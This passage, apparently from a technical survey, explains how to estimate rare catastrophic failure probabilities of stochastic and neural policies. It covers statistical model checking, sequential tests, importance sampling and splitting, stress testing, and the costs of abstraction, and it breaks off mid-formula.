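In the calculations so far, the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If the tester instead keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough, the guarantee fails, even if every interval along the way is a Clopper-Pearson interval, because the width depends on the estimate. An unluckily low number of failures makes the interval narrow, so the tester stops with an estimate that is too low, whereas an unluckily high number makes it wider and sampling continues.

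Suppose a policy's failure probability is just above a limit of 2 in a million, so it should fail the test. The tester recomputes the one-sided 95% upper bound after each run and stops as soon as the bound falls to the limit. This happens if there are no failures in the first 1.50 million runs, at most one in the first 2.37 million, at most two in the first 3.15 million, or at most three in the first 3.88 million. Each of these outcomes has a 5% chance on its own. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 11%, and it keeps growing if the tester continues.

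Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the SMC tools they knew of. When the number of runs was fixed, 5 of 8 tools used a sound method to estimate probabilities, and three of those five used the inefficient Okamoto bound. When the precision was fixed and the tool determined the number of runs, only 2 of 10 used a sound method, and both used Okamoto. Most of the others stopped once some interval was narrow enough. The group has since changed the defaults of its own tool, modes, which now calculates the worst-case Clopper-Pearson number of runs before it starts.

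They also measured this effect on 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis 5,000 times. These problems concerned average rewards rather than probabilities, but the methods were similar. With a fixed 1,000 runs, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true value in 90.8% of repetitions on the worst problem. With the stop-when-narrow rule, it did so in 72.3% of repetitions on its worst problem.

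### The sequential probability ratio test

A tester who only needs a yes-or-no answer can check the results after every run without losing the guarantee. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two failure probabilities, an acceptable p₀ and an unacceptable p₁. It tracks the ratio of the results' likelihood under p₁ to their likelihood under p₀, starting at 1. Each failed run multiplies the ratio by p₁/p₀, and each safe run multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

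If p₀ is 5 in a million and p₁ is 10 in a million, each failure doubles the ratio and each safe run lowers it by about 0.0005%. The tester rejects the policy if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20. With no failures, the tester accepts the policy after about 600,000 runs, and each failure before then adds about 139,000 more. Testing the escalation chain would take about 780,000 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same 5% error limits would take about 3.1 million.

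The guarantee holds even with constant checking because the ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If the true probability is p₀, the ratio's average stays at 1 after any number of runs. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, and so does the ratio. The same argument, applied to the inverse ratio, limits the chance of accepting a policy whose true probability is p₁. If the true probability lies between p₀ and p₁, the test may give either answer. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the user accepts this gap as the precision of the result.

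### Neural networks on a racetrack

Timo Gros (not the Gross of COOL-MC), Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied SMC to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. The network picks the actions in an MDP, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the model checker modes simulates that chain.

The test case is Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car moves on a grid and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the policy picks one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speed by −1, 0 or 1. The track is slippery, so each acceleration has a 20% chance of having no effect. The network receives 15 numbers, including the car's position, its speed and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It learned by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty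 of 20 to 50 for crashing.

Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of crashing from a standing start in every cell of the track, with ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. The probability was mostly below 0.1 on one small track but above 0.5 over large areas of two others, even though the networks were the best that training had produced.

The maps also revealed faults that did not show up in the average reward, the usual measure of training progress. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training episodes all began at the starting line found the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper one.

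They later enlarged one track in steps, until the MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, as the theory predicts, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map because the runs got longer. The number of runs did vary with the quality of the policy. Policies that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed needed fewer runs than those in between. Each query to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, but the whole scaling study, which checked every cell on every map, used 158,377 processing hours.

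These results are strong evidence that SMC can handle neural policies in large environments. But an estimate with ε = 0.01 can't distinguish a crash probability of one in a million from zero, so the results aren't evidence about rare catastrophes.

### PyDSMC: no formal model needed

Most environments in reinforcement learning have no formal model, only a simulator program. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, the field's standard interface. Such a simulator has to provide one function that starts a new run and another that carries out an action and returns the policy's next observation. The user writes a short function that checks whether a finished run counts as a failure, and the tool samples the runs and does the statistics.

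This avoids writing down a probability for every transition, but the result applies to the simulator, which may differ from the real system. A full evaluation took between 2 and 45 minutes on seven of the eight environments the team tested, including simulated walking robots. The eighth, the Atari game Breakout, took more than ten hours.

PyDSMC uses the normal interval and similar methods unless the user requests a sound method. Gros and colleagues explain that the default methods are standard in statistical practice and need fewer runs. In their experiments, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound, needed about twice as many.

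One of their own results shows the risk. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and treated this as precise enough after 1,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the probability could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a collision. The estimate still helped the team understand the policy. The policy reached the goal in only 49% of runs but hardly ever collided, so they concluded that it often stood still until time ran out. For a safety requirement, the user should switch on the sound methods.

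### Learning the model from runs

Another form of SMC uses the runs to learn the environment's transition probabilities and then checks the learned model. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses these counts to compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is a range. A version of value iteration gives an upper bound on the failure probability when it uses the worst values in these ranges, and a lower bound when it uses the best values.

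For the final bounds to hold with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals have to be right at once, so the method divides δ among them. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, use a die to show how weak the usual intervals are. If five throws show no ones, the standard method (Hoeffding's inequality, which for probabilities is the same as the Okamoto bound) gives a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.55 for the probability of a one. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with better intervals such as Clopper-Pearson, and found transitions that need a smaller share of δ or none. Together these changes reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

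The learned model takes up memory, so this approach loses one of SMC's main advantages, but it can bound the failure probability over all possible policies and for runs of any length. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first practical algorithm for this. An earlier method would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on some chains with 12 states.

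The method requires the user to know either which transitions are possible or a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Without either, no number of samples can rule out a transition to catastrophe that is too rare to have appeared.

These algorithms sample in rounds, computing the bounds after each one, and stop once the bounds are close enough together, which is another case of stopping when the result looks good. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that most published versions use the whole of δ again in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Ashok and colleagues had avoided this mistake in their theory by giving each round a smaller share of δ, but a bug prevented their code from doing this properly.

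Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value, so the user can stop sampling at any time, for any reason. One way to build such a sequence extends Wald's idea. For every candidate probability q, the program keeps a ratio like the one in the SPRT, comparing q with a prediction based on the samples so far. When the ratio exceeds 1/δ, the program rules q out. By the fair-game argument, the probability that the program ever rules out the true value is at most δ.

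Their best method applies the same test directly to the average value of the next states. Value iteration needs this average, so the method doesn't have to estimate each transition probability separately. On standard benchmarks, the new approach needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than their corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm, the only earlier algorithm they consider sound.

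For rare failures, a learned model's usefulness depends on where runs can start. In the escalation chain, about 7,000 observed steps from each of levels 1 to 6 would place each upward probability between roughly 0.09 and 0.11, with 95% confidence for all six together. From these 42,000 steps, the learned model gives a failure probability between 0.84 and 3.1 in a million. A million complete runs without a catastrophe would give about the same upper bound. But if every run must start at level 1, only about one in 66,000 reaches level 6, and collecting 7,000 steps from there would take more than 400 million runs.

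## Rare-event simulation: making failures frequent and correcting for it

Rare-event simulation steers runs towards failure and corrects the estimate for the steering. Like SMC, it stores only a few states at a time, so the size of the model hardly matters. Unlike with SMC, the computation it needs does not grow in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed to estimate the escalation chain's failure probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence. The last column is for a chain with the catastrophe at level 10, which makes it about 730 times rarer.

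| Method | Catastrophe at level 7 | Catastrophe at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random runs | 230 million | 167 billion |
| Importance splitting | 113,000 | 253,000 |
| Importance sampling | 48 | 48 |

Both methods come from physics. Importance sampling arose in the Manhattan Project, according to *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012). Importance splitting dates from the 1950s, and one of its first uses was to estimate how many neutrons get through a shield.

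### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal, an altered distribution under which failures are more likely. It then weights each failing run by its likelihood ratio, which is the run's probability in the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

Write P for the original distribution and Q for the proposal. The failure probability is the sum of P(run) over all failing runs, and

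Σ P(run) = Σ Q(run) · P(run)/Q(run).

The right-hand side is the average weight of runs drawn from Q, counting safe runs as 0. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any proposal Q that gives every failing run a positive probability. The choice of proposal affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from that average.

In the escalation chain, a good proposal swaps the two probabilities, so that a run moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Each upward move multiplies the weight by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each downward move multiplies it by 9. Every failing run makes six more upward moves than downward ones, so its weight is always (1/9)⁶ = 1/531,441. About 89% of the runs now fail, and

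0.889 · 1/531,441 ≈ 0.00000167.

The only quantity left to estimate is the fraction of runs that fail. Because this fraction is large, about 48 runs give the same precision as 230 million runs of plain sampling (both counts use the normal approximation). The swapped runs average 6.5 steps, so at one second per step, the 48 runs would take about five minutes, compared with nine years for plain sampling.

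Suppose 43 of the 48 runs fail. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the fraction of failing runs is 77% to 97%. Multiplying by the weight, 1/531,441, gives a sound interval for the failure probability, from 1.46 to 1.82 in a million, so 48 runs are enough to show that the chain meets a limit of 2 in a million. Even without sampling, the failure probability cannot exceed the weight, because the fraction cannot exceed 1. This is the same bound that the hand-checked certificate proved.

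Most systems are less convenient. The weights usually differ from run to run, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate.

### Finding a good proposal

The variance of a single weighted run is

Σ P(run)²/Q(run) − p²,

where p is the failure probability and the sum again covers the failing runs. The variance is zero if Q(run) = P(run)/p for every failing run, which means that the proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures. Every run then fails with weight p, and one run gives the exact answer.

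For the escalation chain, this ideal proposal moves up from level i with probability 0.1 · h(i+1)/h(i). This probability is 1 at level 1, 0.91 at level 2, 0.901 at level 3 and almost exactly 0.9 at higher levels, which is why the simple swap works so well. But the formula contains the probabilities that the tester wants to estimate.

The cross-entropy method looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one among those with a few adjustable parameters. It measures the distance from the ideal proposal Q* to a candidate Q as the sum of Q*(run) · log(Q*(run)/Q(run)). Since Q* is fixed, minimising this distance is the same as maximising

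Σ P(run) · log Q(run)

over the failing runs. The sum is itself an average that importance sampling can estimate, so the program draws runs from a provisional proposal, uses them to find a better one, and repeats.

Suppose the proposal for the chain has a single parameter u, the probability of moving up at any level. With u = 0.5, one run in seven reaches the catastrophe. A run that climbs straight to level 7 has weight 0.2⁶, and each step down, together with the step up that recovers it, multiplies the weight by 0.36. The cross-entropy method sets the new u to the weighted fraction of moves in failing runs that go up. With enough runs, the new u is about 0.917, and sampling from that proposal again takes about 48 runs to reach a precision of 10%.

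A large model has too many states to give each one its own parameter. Jégourel and colleagues instead use one parameter for each command in the model's written description, such as "component 3 fails" or "component 3 is repaired", to scale how often that command occurs. They tested this on a model of three chemical reactions with about 10¹⁵ states. Twenty rounds of 1,000 runs found parameters that cut the variance by a factor of about 10 million. That factor is based on the sample variance, which they warn can be a very poor estimate of the true variance. A second model, of components that fail and get repaired, had only 40,320 states, so PRISM could compute the true probability. For this model, the average estimate was 1.7% too low and the variance fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

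The method is hard to start because its first round must contain at least a few failures. Jégourel and colleagues tried random parameters until a failure appeared, which took at most ten attempts in the chemical model. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first spread the proposal widely enough to reach the failures, then fit it closely in a separate stage. They also restrict the final proposal so that its variance is finite, though they note that this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of runs.

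### Importance splitting

Importance splitting copies the runs that have come closer to failure and continues each copy with fresh random numbers. It does not change the model's probabilities, so the program never has to calculate a likelihood ratio. The simulator only has to be able to save a state and restart from it.

The method relies on the fact that a run must pass through every intermediate level before it reaches the catastrophe. The failure probability is therefore a product of stage probabilities, each of which is the chance of reaching the next level for a run that has reached the current one. In the escalation chain the stage probabilities are h(1)/h(2), h(2)/h(3) and so on:

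0.100 · 0.110 · 0.111 · 0.111 · 0.111 · 0.111 ≈ 0.00000167.

These are the same six fractions used to solve the equations by substitution in exact model checking. Splitting estimates them by sampling instead, and none of them is small.

The simplest version, called fixed effort, uses the same number of runs in every stage. The program starts 1,000 runs at level 1 and continues each until it reaches level 2 or returns to level 0. About 100 reach level 2. The program then starts 1,000 new runs at level 2, and about 110 of them reach level 3, and so on. In a larger system, the runs reach a level in many different states, and the program picks the new starting states at random from these.

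A stage probability pᵢ estimated from n runs has a relative variance of (1 − pᵢ)/(n · pᵢ), and for a product these add up. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, build an approximate confidence interval on this sum. For the chain it is

(9 + 8.1 + 8.01 + 8 + 8 + 8)/1,000 ≈ 0.049,

whose square root gives a standard error of about 22%. Plain sampling would need 12 million runs for the same precision, compared with 6,000 here. If the estimate happened to equal the true value, the 95% interval would be 1.17 to 2.96 in a million. About 7,000 runs per stage would bring its upper end down to 2 in a million.

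Moving the catastrophe to level 10 adds three stages of 1,000 runs each and raises the standard error only to 27%. Splitting still needs far more runs than importance sampling for this chain, but importance sampling has a nearly ideal proposal here, and one that good is rarely so easy to find.

Another version, RESTART, splits a run into several copies every time it climbs past a threshold, instead of running the stages one after the other. A copy ends if it falls back below the threshold where it was made, and only the original continues. If every run in the escalation chain split into nine on entering each of levels 2 to 6, a starting run would lead to about 0.1 catastrophes on average, and each catastrophe would count as 1/9⁵ = 1/59,049 of a failure.

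The tester also has to choose the levels. If they are too far apart, few or no runs get from one to the next, and if they are too close together, the program wastes time copying runs. An adaptive algorithm can choose them during the simulation. It completes a batch of runs, records the highest point each one reached, and sets the next level so that a chosen share of the runs, say a tenth, reached it. It discards the rest and replaces them with copies of the runs that reached the level, which continue from there.

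*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that engineers call this approach subset simulation. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves that a family of such algorithms gives unbiased estimates even though they choose the levels from the same runs that provide the estimate.

Adaptive splitting has to store its runs and compare them centrally, which makes it hard to divide among computers. Jegourel and colleagues suggest finding good levels with a short adaptive simulation, then running a fixed-level algorithm on many machines to get the final estimate.

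### Importance functions

In the escalation chain the levels are obvious, but for a robot or a power grid someone has to supply an importance function, which scores each state by how close it is to failure. The ideal function ranks states exactly by their probability of failing. With a poor one, the estimate is still correct on average, but the simulation can copy the wrong runs and waste nearly all the computation.

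Tools can derive an importance function automatically. They search backwards from the unsafe states, much as exact model checkers do to find the states that cannot fail, and count the fewest transitions from each state to a failure. States with lower counts get higher importance. Large systems have too many states for a full backward search, so the tools work on one component at a time and combine the results. An approximate function is enough because it only guides the copying.

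Counting transitions ignores both their probabilities and time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with mains power and a backup battery. The battery fails between 9.8 and 12 time units after it was last renewed, and repairing it takes at most 0.1. The mains power fails after at most 20 time units. The system goes down only if the mains power fails during a battery repair. This happens most quickly when the battery fails shortly after 9.8, is repaired, and fails again just before the mains power does, close to time 20.

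An ordinary importance function gives every starting state the same value, because both components are working in all of them. But a simulator draws the failure times in advance, so some starting states are much closer to failure than others. If the battery will fail at time 9.9 and the mains at 19.9, the system can fail after four events. If the mains will fail at 18.4 instead, system failure takes at least fourteen events. Dengler and colleagues extend the backward search to record which ranges of timer values can still lead to a failure, and in how many events.

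They tested this on a system of four components that fails if the components break in a particular order before time 1,248. The true probability is about 0.52 in a million. After 30 minutes of simulation, splitting with the ordinary function gave a 95% interval of ±0.70 in a million, and the time-sensitive function reduced this to ±0.14. Narrowing the interval that much by adding runs would take about 25 times as many. In a separate test with only 50,000 runs, neither plain sampling nor ordinary splitting produced any failures, but every time-sensitive version did. They designed the system to show the effect, so these gains are close to a best case.

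Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, added two improvements. The first is to redraw the timers during a run, given the time that has already passed, so that a run no longer depends on a lucky combination of times drawn at the start. The second is to stop any run that can no longer reach a failure before the deadline. On the same four-component system, they compared the methods after 20 minutes of simulation:

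| Method | Narrowest 95% interval (in a million) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | ±0.14 |
| Splitting, ordinary importance function | ±0.12 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive function | ±0.026 |
| The same with redrawn timers and early stopping | ±0.0031 |

The last interval is about 45 times narrower than the first, and plain sampling would need about 2,000 times as many runs to match it. Ordinary splitting barely narrowed the interval. The time-sensitive function made it four to five times narrower than ordinary splitting did, and redrawn timers and early stopping together narrowed it by a further factor of about eight.

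Another test used a queue that overflows with a probability of about 17 in a billion. The interval shrank from ±7.5 in a billion with plain sampling to ±0.29 in a billion, although the first figure is unreliable because plain sampling produced only three overflows. In a larger system with twelve components, plain sampling produced no failures in 17 million runs, while the best splitting method estimated the failure probability at 27 ± 0.8 in a billion. However, some of the 95% intervals for that system do not overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true value.

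The benefit depends on which values the timers can take. If every timer can take any positive value, as many standard distributions allow, redrawing can always produce a favourable order of events. Dengler and colleagues prove that, with redrawing, the function based on that order is then identical to the ordinary one, which takes less computation.

### Neural policies in simulators

Neither splitting nor importance sampling requires access to the policy's internals. Splitting can treat a neural network as part of the simulator, as statistical model checking does. Importance sampling has to change some probabilities, but these can be the environment's rather than the policy's.

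Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, alter the disturbances that act on the system, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind. In a run of T steps, the original model draws the disturbance xₜ in state sₜ with probability d(xₜ|sₜ) and the proposal draws it with probability q(xₜ|sₜ). Everything else in the run, including the policy's choice of action, has the same probability in both, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. The weight is

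d(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁) · … · d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T).

Delecki and colleagues use a second neural network as the proposal. It takes the current state as input and outputs a distribution over disturbances, and it is trained to minimise the same distance as the cross-entropy method. To overcome the cold start, they count near misses as partial failures during training. In one test, where a controller had to keep a pendulum upright, the proposal learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. Runs using the proposal failed in both directions, whereas all 200 plain runs in the comparison stayed safe. On four test systems, their method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

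Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, change only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track. They train a network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. If the rest of the run is random, the best proposal distribution is proportional to P(x) · √f(x), where P(x) is the original probability of x. A start that is 100 times as likely to lead to failure as another, but equally common, should therefore be sampled only 10 times as often. They draw a start from the original distribution, keep it with probability √f(x), and run the agent only from the starts they keep. This saves computation because drawing a start takes much less of it than running the agent.

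The predictor needs examples of failures, and a good agent provides few. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. They therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The predicted probabilities can all be too high by the same factor without affecting the proposal, which depends only on their relative sizes. The approach assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, and an estimate can be far too low if the proposal gives too little probability to one way of failing.

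Learned proposals are now used on real robots as well as simulated ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned risk score to choose the terrain for a simulated four-legged robot whose policy fails in about 0.036% of runs. At that rate, 120,000 plain runs would produce about 43 failures on average. When the risk score chose the terrain, the policy failed at least 681 times, and the weights corrected for the higher failure rate.

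They also carried out 50 weighted trials with a real robot arm. The weights were so uneven that these trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4, where

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The formula gives 50 if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if a single trial has nearly all the weight. Sampling guided by a risk score can therefore produce many more failures and still give a rather imprecise estimate.

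A common safeguard against large weights is the defensive mixture, which still draws some samples from the original distribution P. If their share is 10%, the sampling distribution Q is at least 0.1 · P everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to get a high-confidence bound on the failure probability, which would be much harder with unlimited weights. He et al. reserve 1% for uniform sampling. When they apply this at every step, the caps on the weights multiply over the run, so the total weight can still be very large.

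Other designs differ mainly in how they direct sampling towards failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) follows the gradient of a safety score towards failure, and in one of its experiments compares two learned approaches to autonomous navigation. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the proposal distribution by altering the model's weights.

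### Finding a failure is a different task

Much testing of autonomous vehicles and aircraft systems looks for failures without estimating their probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Only the third task produces a number that can be compared with a safety limit.

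Adaptive stress testing is the best-known method for finding the most likely failure. It turns the usual arrangement of reinforcement learning around. The system under test becomes part of the environment, and a learning agent controls the chance events, such as sensor errors or the movements of pedestrians. The agent gets a reward for causing a failure and loses reward for choosing improbable events, so it learns to look for

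the run with the highest probability, among all runs that end in failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system by searching for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and used less computation.

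The probability of the most likely failing run is only a lower bound on the failure probability, and can be far below it. In the escalation chain, the most likely failing run is six upward moves in a row. It has a probability of one in a million, which is 60% of the total failure probability. In the version with finer time steps, where the level changes only once in a million steps, the same six moves have a probability of 10⁻⁴². The chance of ever reaching level 7 is still 1.67 in a million, but it is spread over an enormous number of runs.

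Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, including accidents that no driver could have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

Uesato and colleagues show how different finding a failure quickly can be from estimating the failure probability. The fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the most dangerous start, but this would give almost no information about the average failure probability over all starts. Their search, which picks the most dangerous of many random starts, typically found a failure within 5 episodes in a driving simulator, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000.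 These factors, about 200 and 3,000, measure how much faster the search finds a failure, not the precision of an estimate. The failures it finds can still help with estimation, because the cross-entropy method lacks failures in its first round.

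## State-space explosion and the price of abstraction

Exact model checking, unlike the sampling methods, stores every state that a run can reach, and the number of these states multiplies when a system has several parts.

Suppose ten copies of the escalation chain run at once, one for each of ten servers, and a catastrophe happens if any copy reaches level 7. At each step, one randomly chosen unfinished copy makes a move. The copies affect each other, because a copy's probability of moving up is 0.1 plus 0.01 for every other copy at level 4 or higher. A state must list all ten levels, so there are 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible states. Twenty copies have about 10¹⁸. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take 8.6 gigabytes for ten copies and about 9 billion gigabytes for twenty.

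Simulating one run of twenty copies takes only about twenty times as much computation as simulating one run of a single copy, because the run has about 25 moves instead of 1.25. Twenty copies also fail more often than one, so the tester needs fewer runs.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of ordinary value iteration at a few million states, because larger models run out of time or memory. The verified code in mcsta reached 100 million states, still only a tenth of the number needed to model the ten servers. Advocates of exact model checking reply that a tool rarely has to list all the states one by one.

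### Sharing, merging and splitting up

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the state, with identical parts of the chart stored only once. Each level from 0 to 7 takes three bits, and at level 7 all three are 1. Ten copies have 791 million unsafe joint states, but their diagram needs only 30 questions, one for each bit of each copy. If all three bits of a copy are 1, the state is unsafe. If any of them is 0, the chart leads to the questions for the next copy. Twenty copies need 60 questions.

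A variant of the diagram ends in numbers instead of yes or no, so it can store probabilities. It saves memory only where many states share a number. Since the ten copies are identical, the 282 million safe joint states have at most 8,008 different failure probabilities. If each server had slightly different transition probabilities, nearly every safe state could have its own failure probability, and the diagram would save very little memory. A neural policy can cause the same problem, because its actions need not follow any pattern that would keep the diagram small.

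Merging equivalent states is even more effective here, because only the number of copies at each level matters. It leaves the failure probability exactly the same and reduces the model to 19,448 states for ten copies and 888,030 for twenty, which interval iteration can easily handle. But a hundred copies would still have 26 billion merged states, and the merging is exact only if the copies are identical.

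Compositional analysis examines the parts separately and combines the results. An analyst who looks at one copy alone doesn't know the levels of the other nine, so a safe bound has to assume the worst case, an upward probability of 0.19 at every step. The gambler's-ruin formula then gives a failure probability of 128 in a million for one copy, and summing over ten copies gives 1,275 in a million. The true value is about 17 in a million, because two copies are rarely at high levels at the same time. The calculation needs only six equations, but its bound is about 75 times the true value. Compositional analysis works well when the parts barely interact or when the analyst can prove a tighter bound on their interaction than the worst case.

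### Exploring only the likely states

Partial exploration leaves out unlikely states and counts reaching them as a catastrophe. In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) define a core as a set of states that a run leaves with probability less than ε, whichever actions the policy picks. The probability of reaching a catastrophe without leaving the core is therefore less than ε below the true probability of catastrophe, so adding ε gives a sound upper bound.

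Their algorithm finds a core by simulation. For every state it has seen, it stores an upper bound, initially 1, on the chance of reaching unexplored states. It simulates a path, favouring next states that are both likely and have a high bound, and adds any new states to the core. It then works back along the path, replacing each state's bound with the average of its successors' bounds and taking the worst action if there are several. It also detects loops that would otherwise keep a bound at 1 forever. It stops when the initial state's bound drops below ε. The random runs affect only which states the algorithm explores, so the final bound is proven and has no sampling error.

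Křetínský and Meggendorfer give the example of an aircraft whose computer suffers a dangerous bit flip with probability 10⁻¹⁰ during a flight. The recovery procedure may have many states, but if the required precision is one in a million, the tool can skip them all by assuming that every bit flip causes a crash.

The ten servers are also a good case. If we ignore the effect of the copies on each other, the average of 9 to the power of the total level stays the same from one move to the next, as in the hand-checked certificate. By the fair-game argument used for the SPRT, the chance that the total level ever rises from 10 to 17 is at most 1/9⁷, or 0.21 in a million. A tool could therefore explore only the 4.9 million joint states with a total of at most 16 and count everything else as a catastrophe, which would raise a failure probability of 17 in a million by at most 0.21 in a million. With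 twenty copies, the same rule would leave about 5 trillion states to explore. A smaller core may exist, but Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that deciding whether an MDP has a core of a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

For catastrophe bounds, ε must be well below the limit, and the states just before a catastrophe are themselves unlikely. In a single escalation chain, leaving out only level 6 would raise the bound from 1.67 to 15 in a million. Partial exploration helps most when the model contains a great many states that are much less likely to be reached than the catastrophe.

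### What grouping costs

Many systems have no finite list of states. Positions and speeds are real numbers, and it is unclear what should count as a state for a language-model agent. Abstraction handles infinitely many states by grouping them into a smaller model. To keep the bound sound, we have to assume that a run is always in the most dangerous state of its group.

The escalation chain shows how much this assumption can loosen the bound. If we group levels 1 and 2, levels 3 and 4, and levels 5 and 6, the worst state in the first group is level 2. From there the run moves up to the next group with probability 0.1 or down to level 1, which is in the same group. Because the abstract model doesn't distinguish level 1 from level 2, the bound treats the run as if it were at level 2 again. Under this assumption, the run never reaches level 0 and eventually moves up. The same happens in the other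 two groups, so the bound on ever reaching level 7 is 1. With a limit of seven steps, the bound is the probability of at least three upward moves in seven, which is 0.026, while the true probability is one in a million.

Refinement splits groups that make the bound too loose:

| Groups in the model | Bound on ever reaching level 7 |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 1 |
| 1, 2, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.011 |
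| 1, 2, 3, 4, {5, 6} | 0.000135 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.00000167 |

Only the model with no grouped states gives a bound close to the true probability. Each carelessly chosen group of states loosens the bound by a factor of about 80 to 90, and in a continuous system some grouping always remains.

### Bounding a neural policy region by region

Bacci and Parker apply abstraction to stochastic neural policies in continuous state spaces. In their setting, the environment is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of action. They want an upper bound on the probability of failing within k steps from any state in a starting region.

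Each abstract state is a polyhedron, a region described by linear inequalities. When one car follows another, for example, a region might contain all states with a gap of 20 to 25 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 2 metres per second. That region is a box, but a polyhedron can also have slanted sides, which often fit the reachable states more closely.

The policy gives slightly different action probabilities at each point of a region, so the method needs a range for each action. The network's last layer outputs a number xᵢ for every action i, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. To bound the outputs, Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Apart from its activation functions, the network is linear. A common activation function, ReLU, outputs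 y = max(0, z) for an input z. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear constraints and a variable b that is 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · b, y ≤ z − l · (1 − b).

The constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. A solver can then find the lowest and highest value of each output over the whole region. Each unit that could be on or off within the region adds a yes-or-no variable, so the method suits small networks.

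The outputs still have to go through softmax. Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the bounds on xᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(xᵢ) gives

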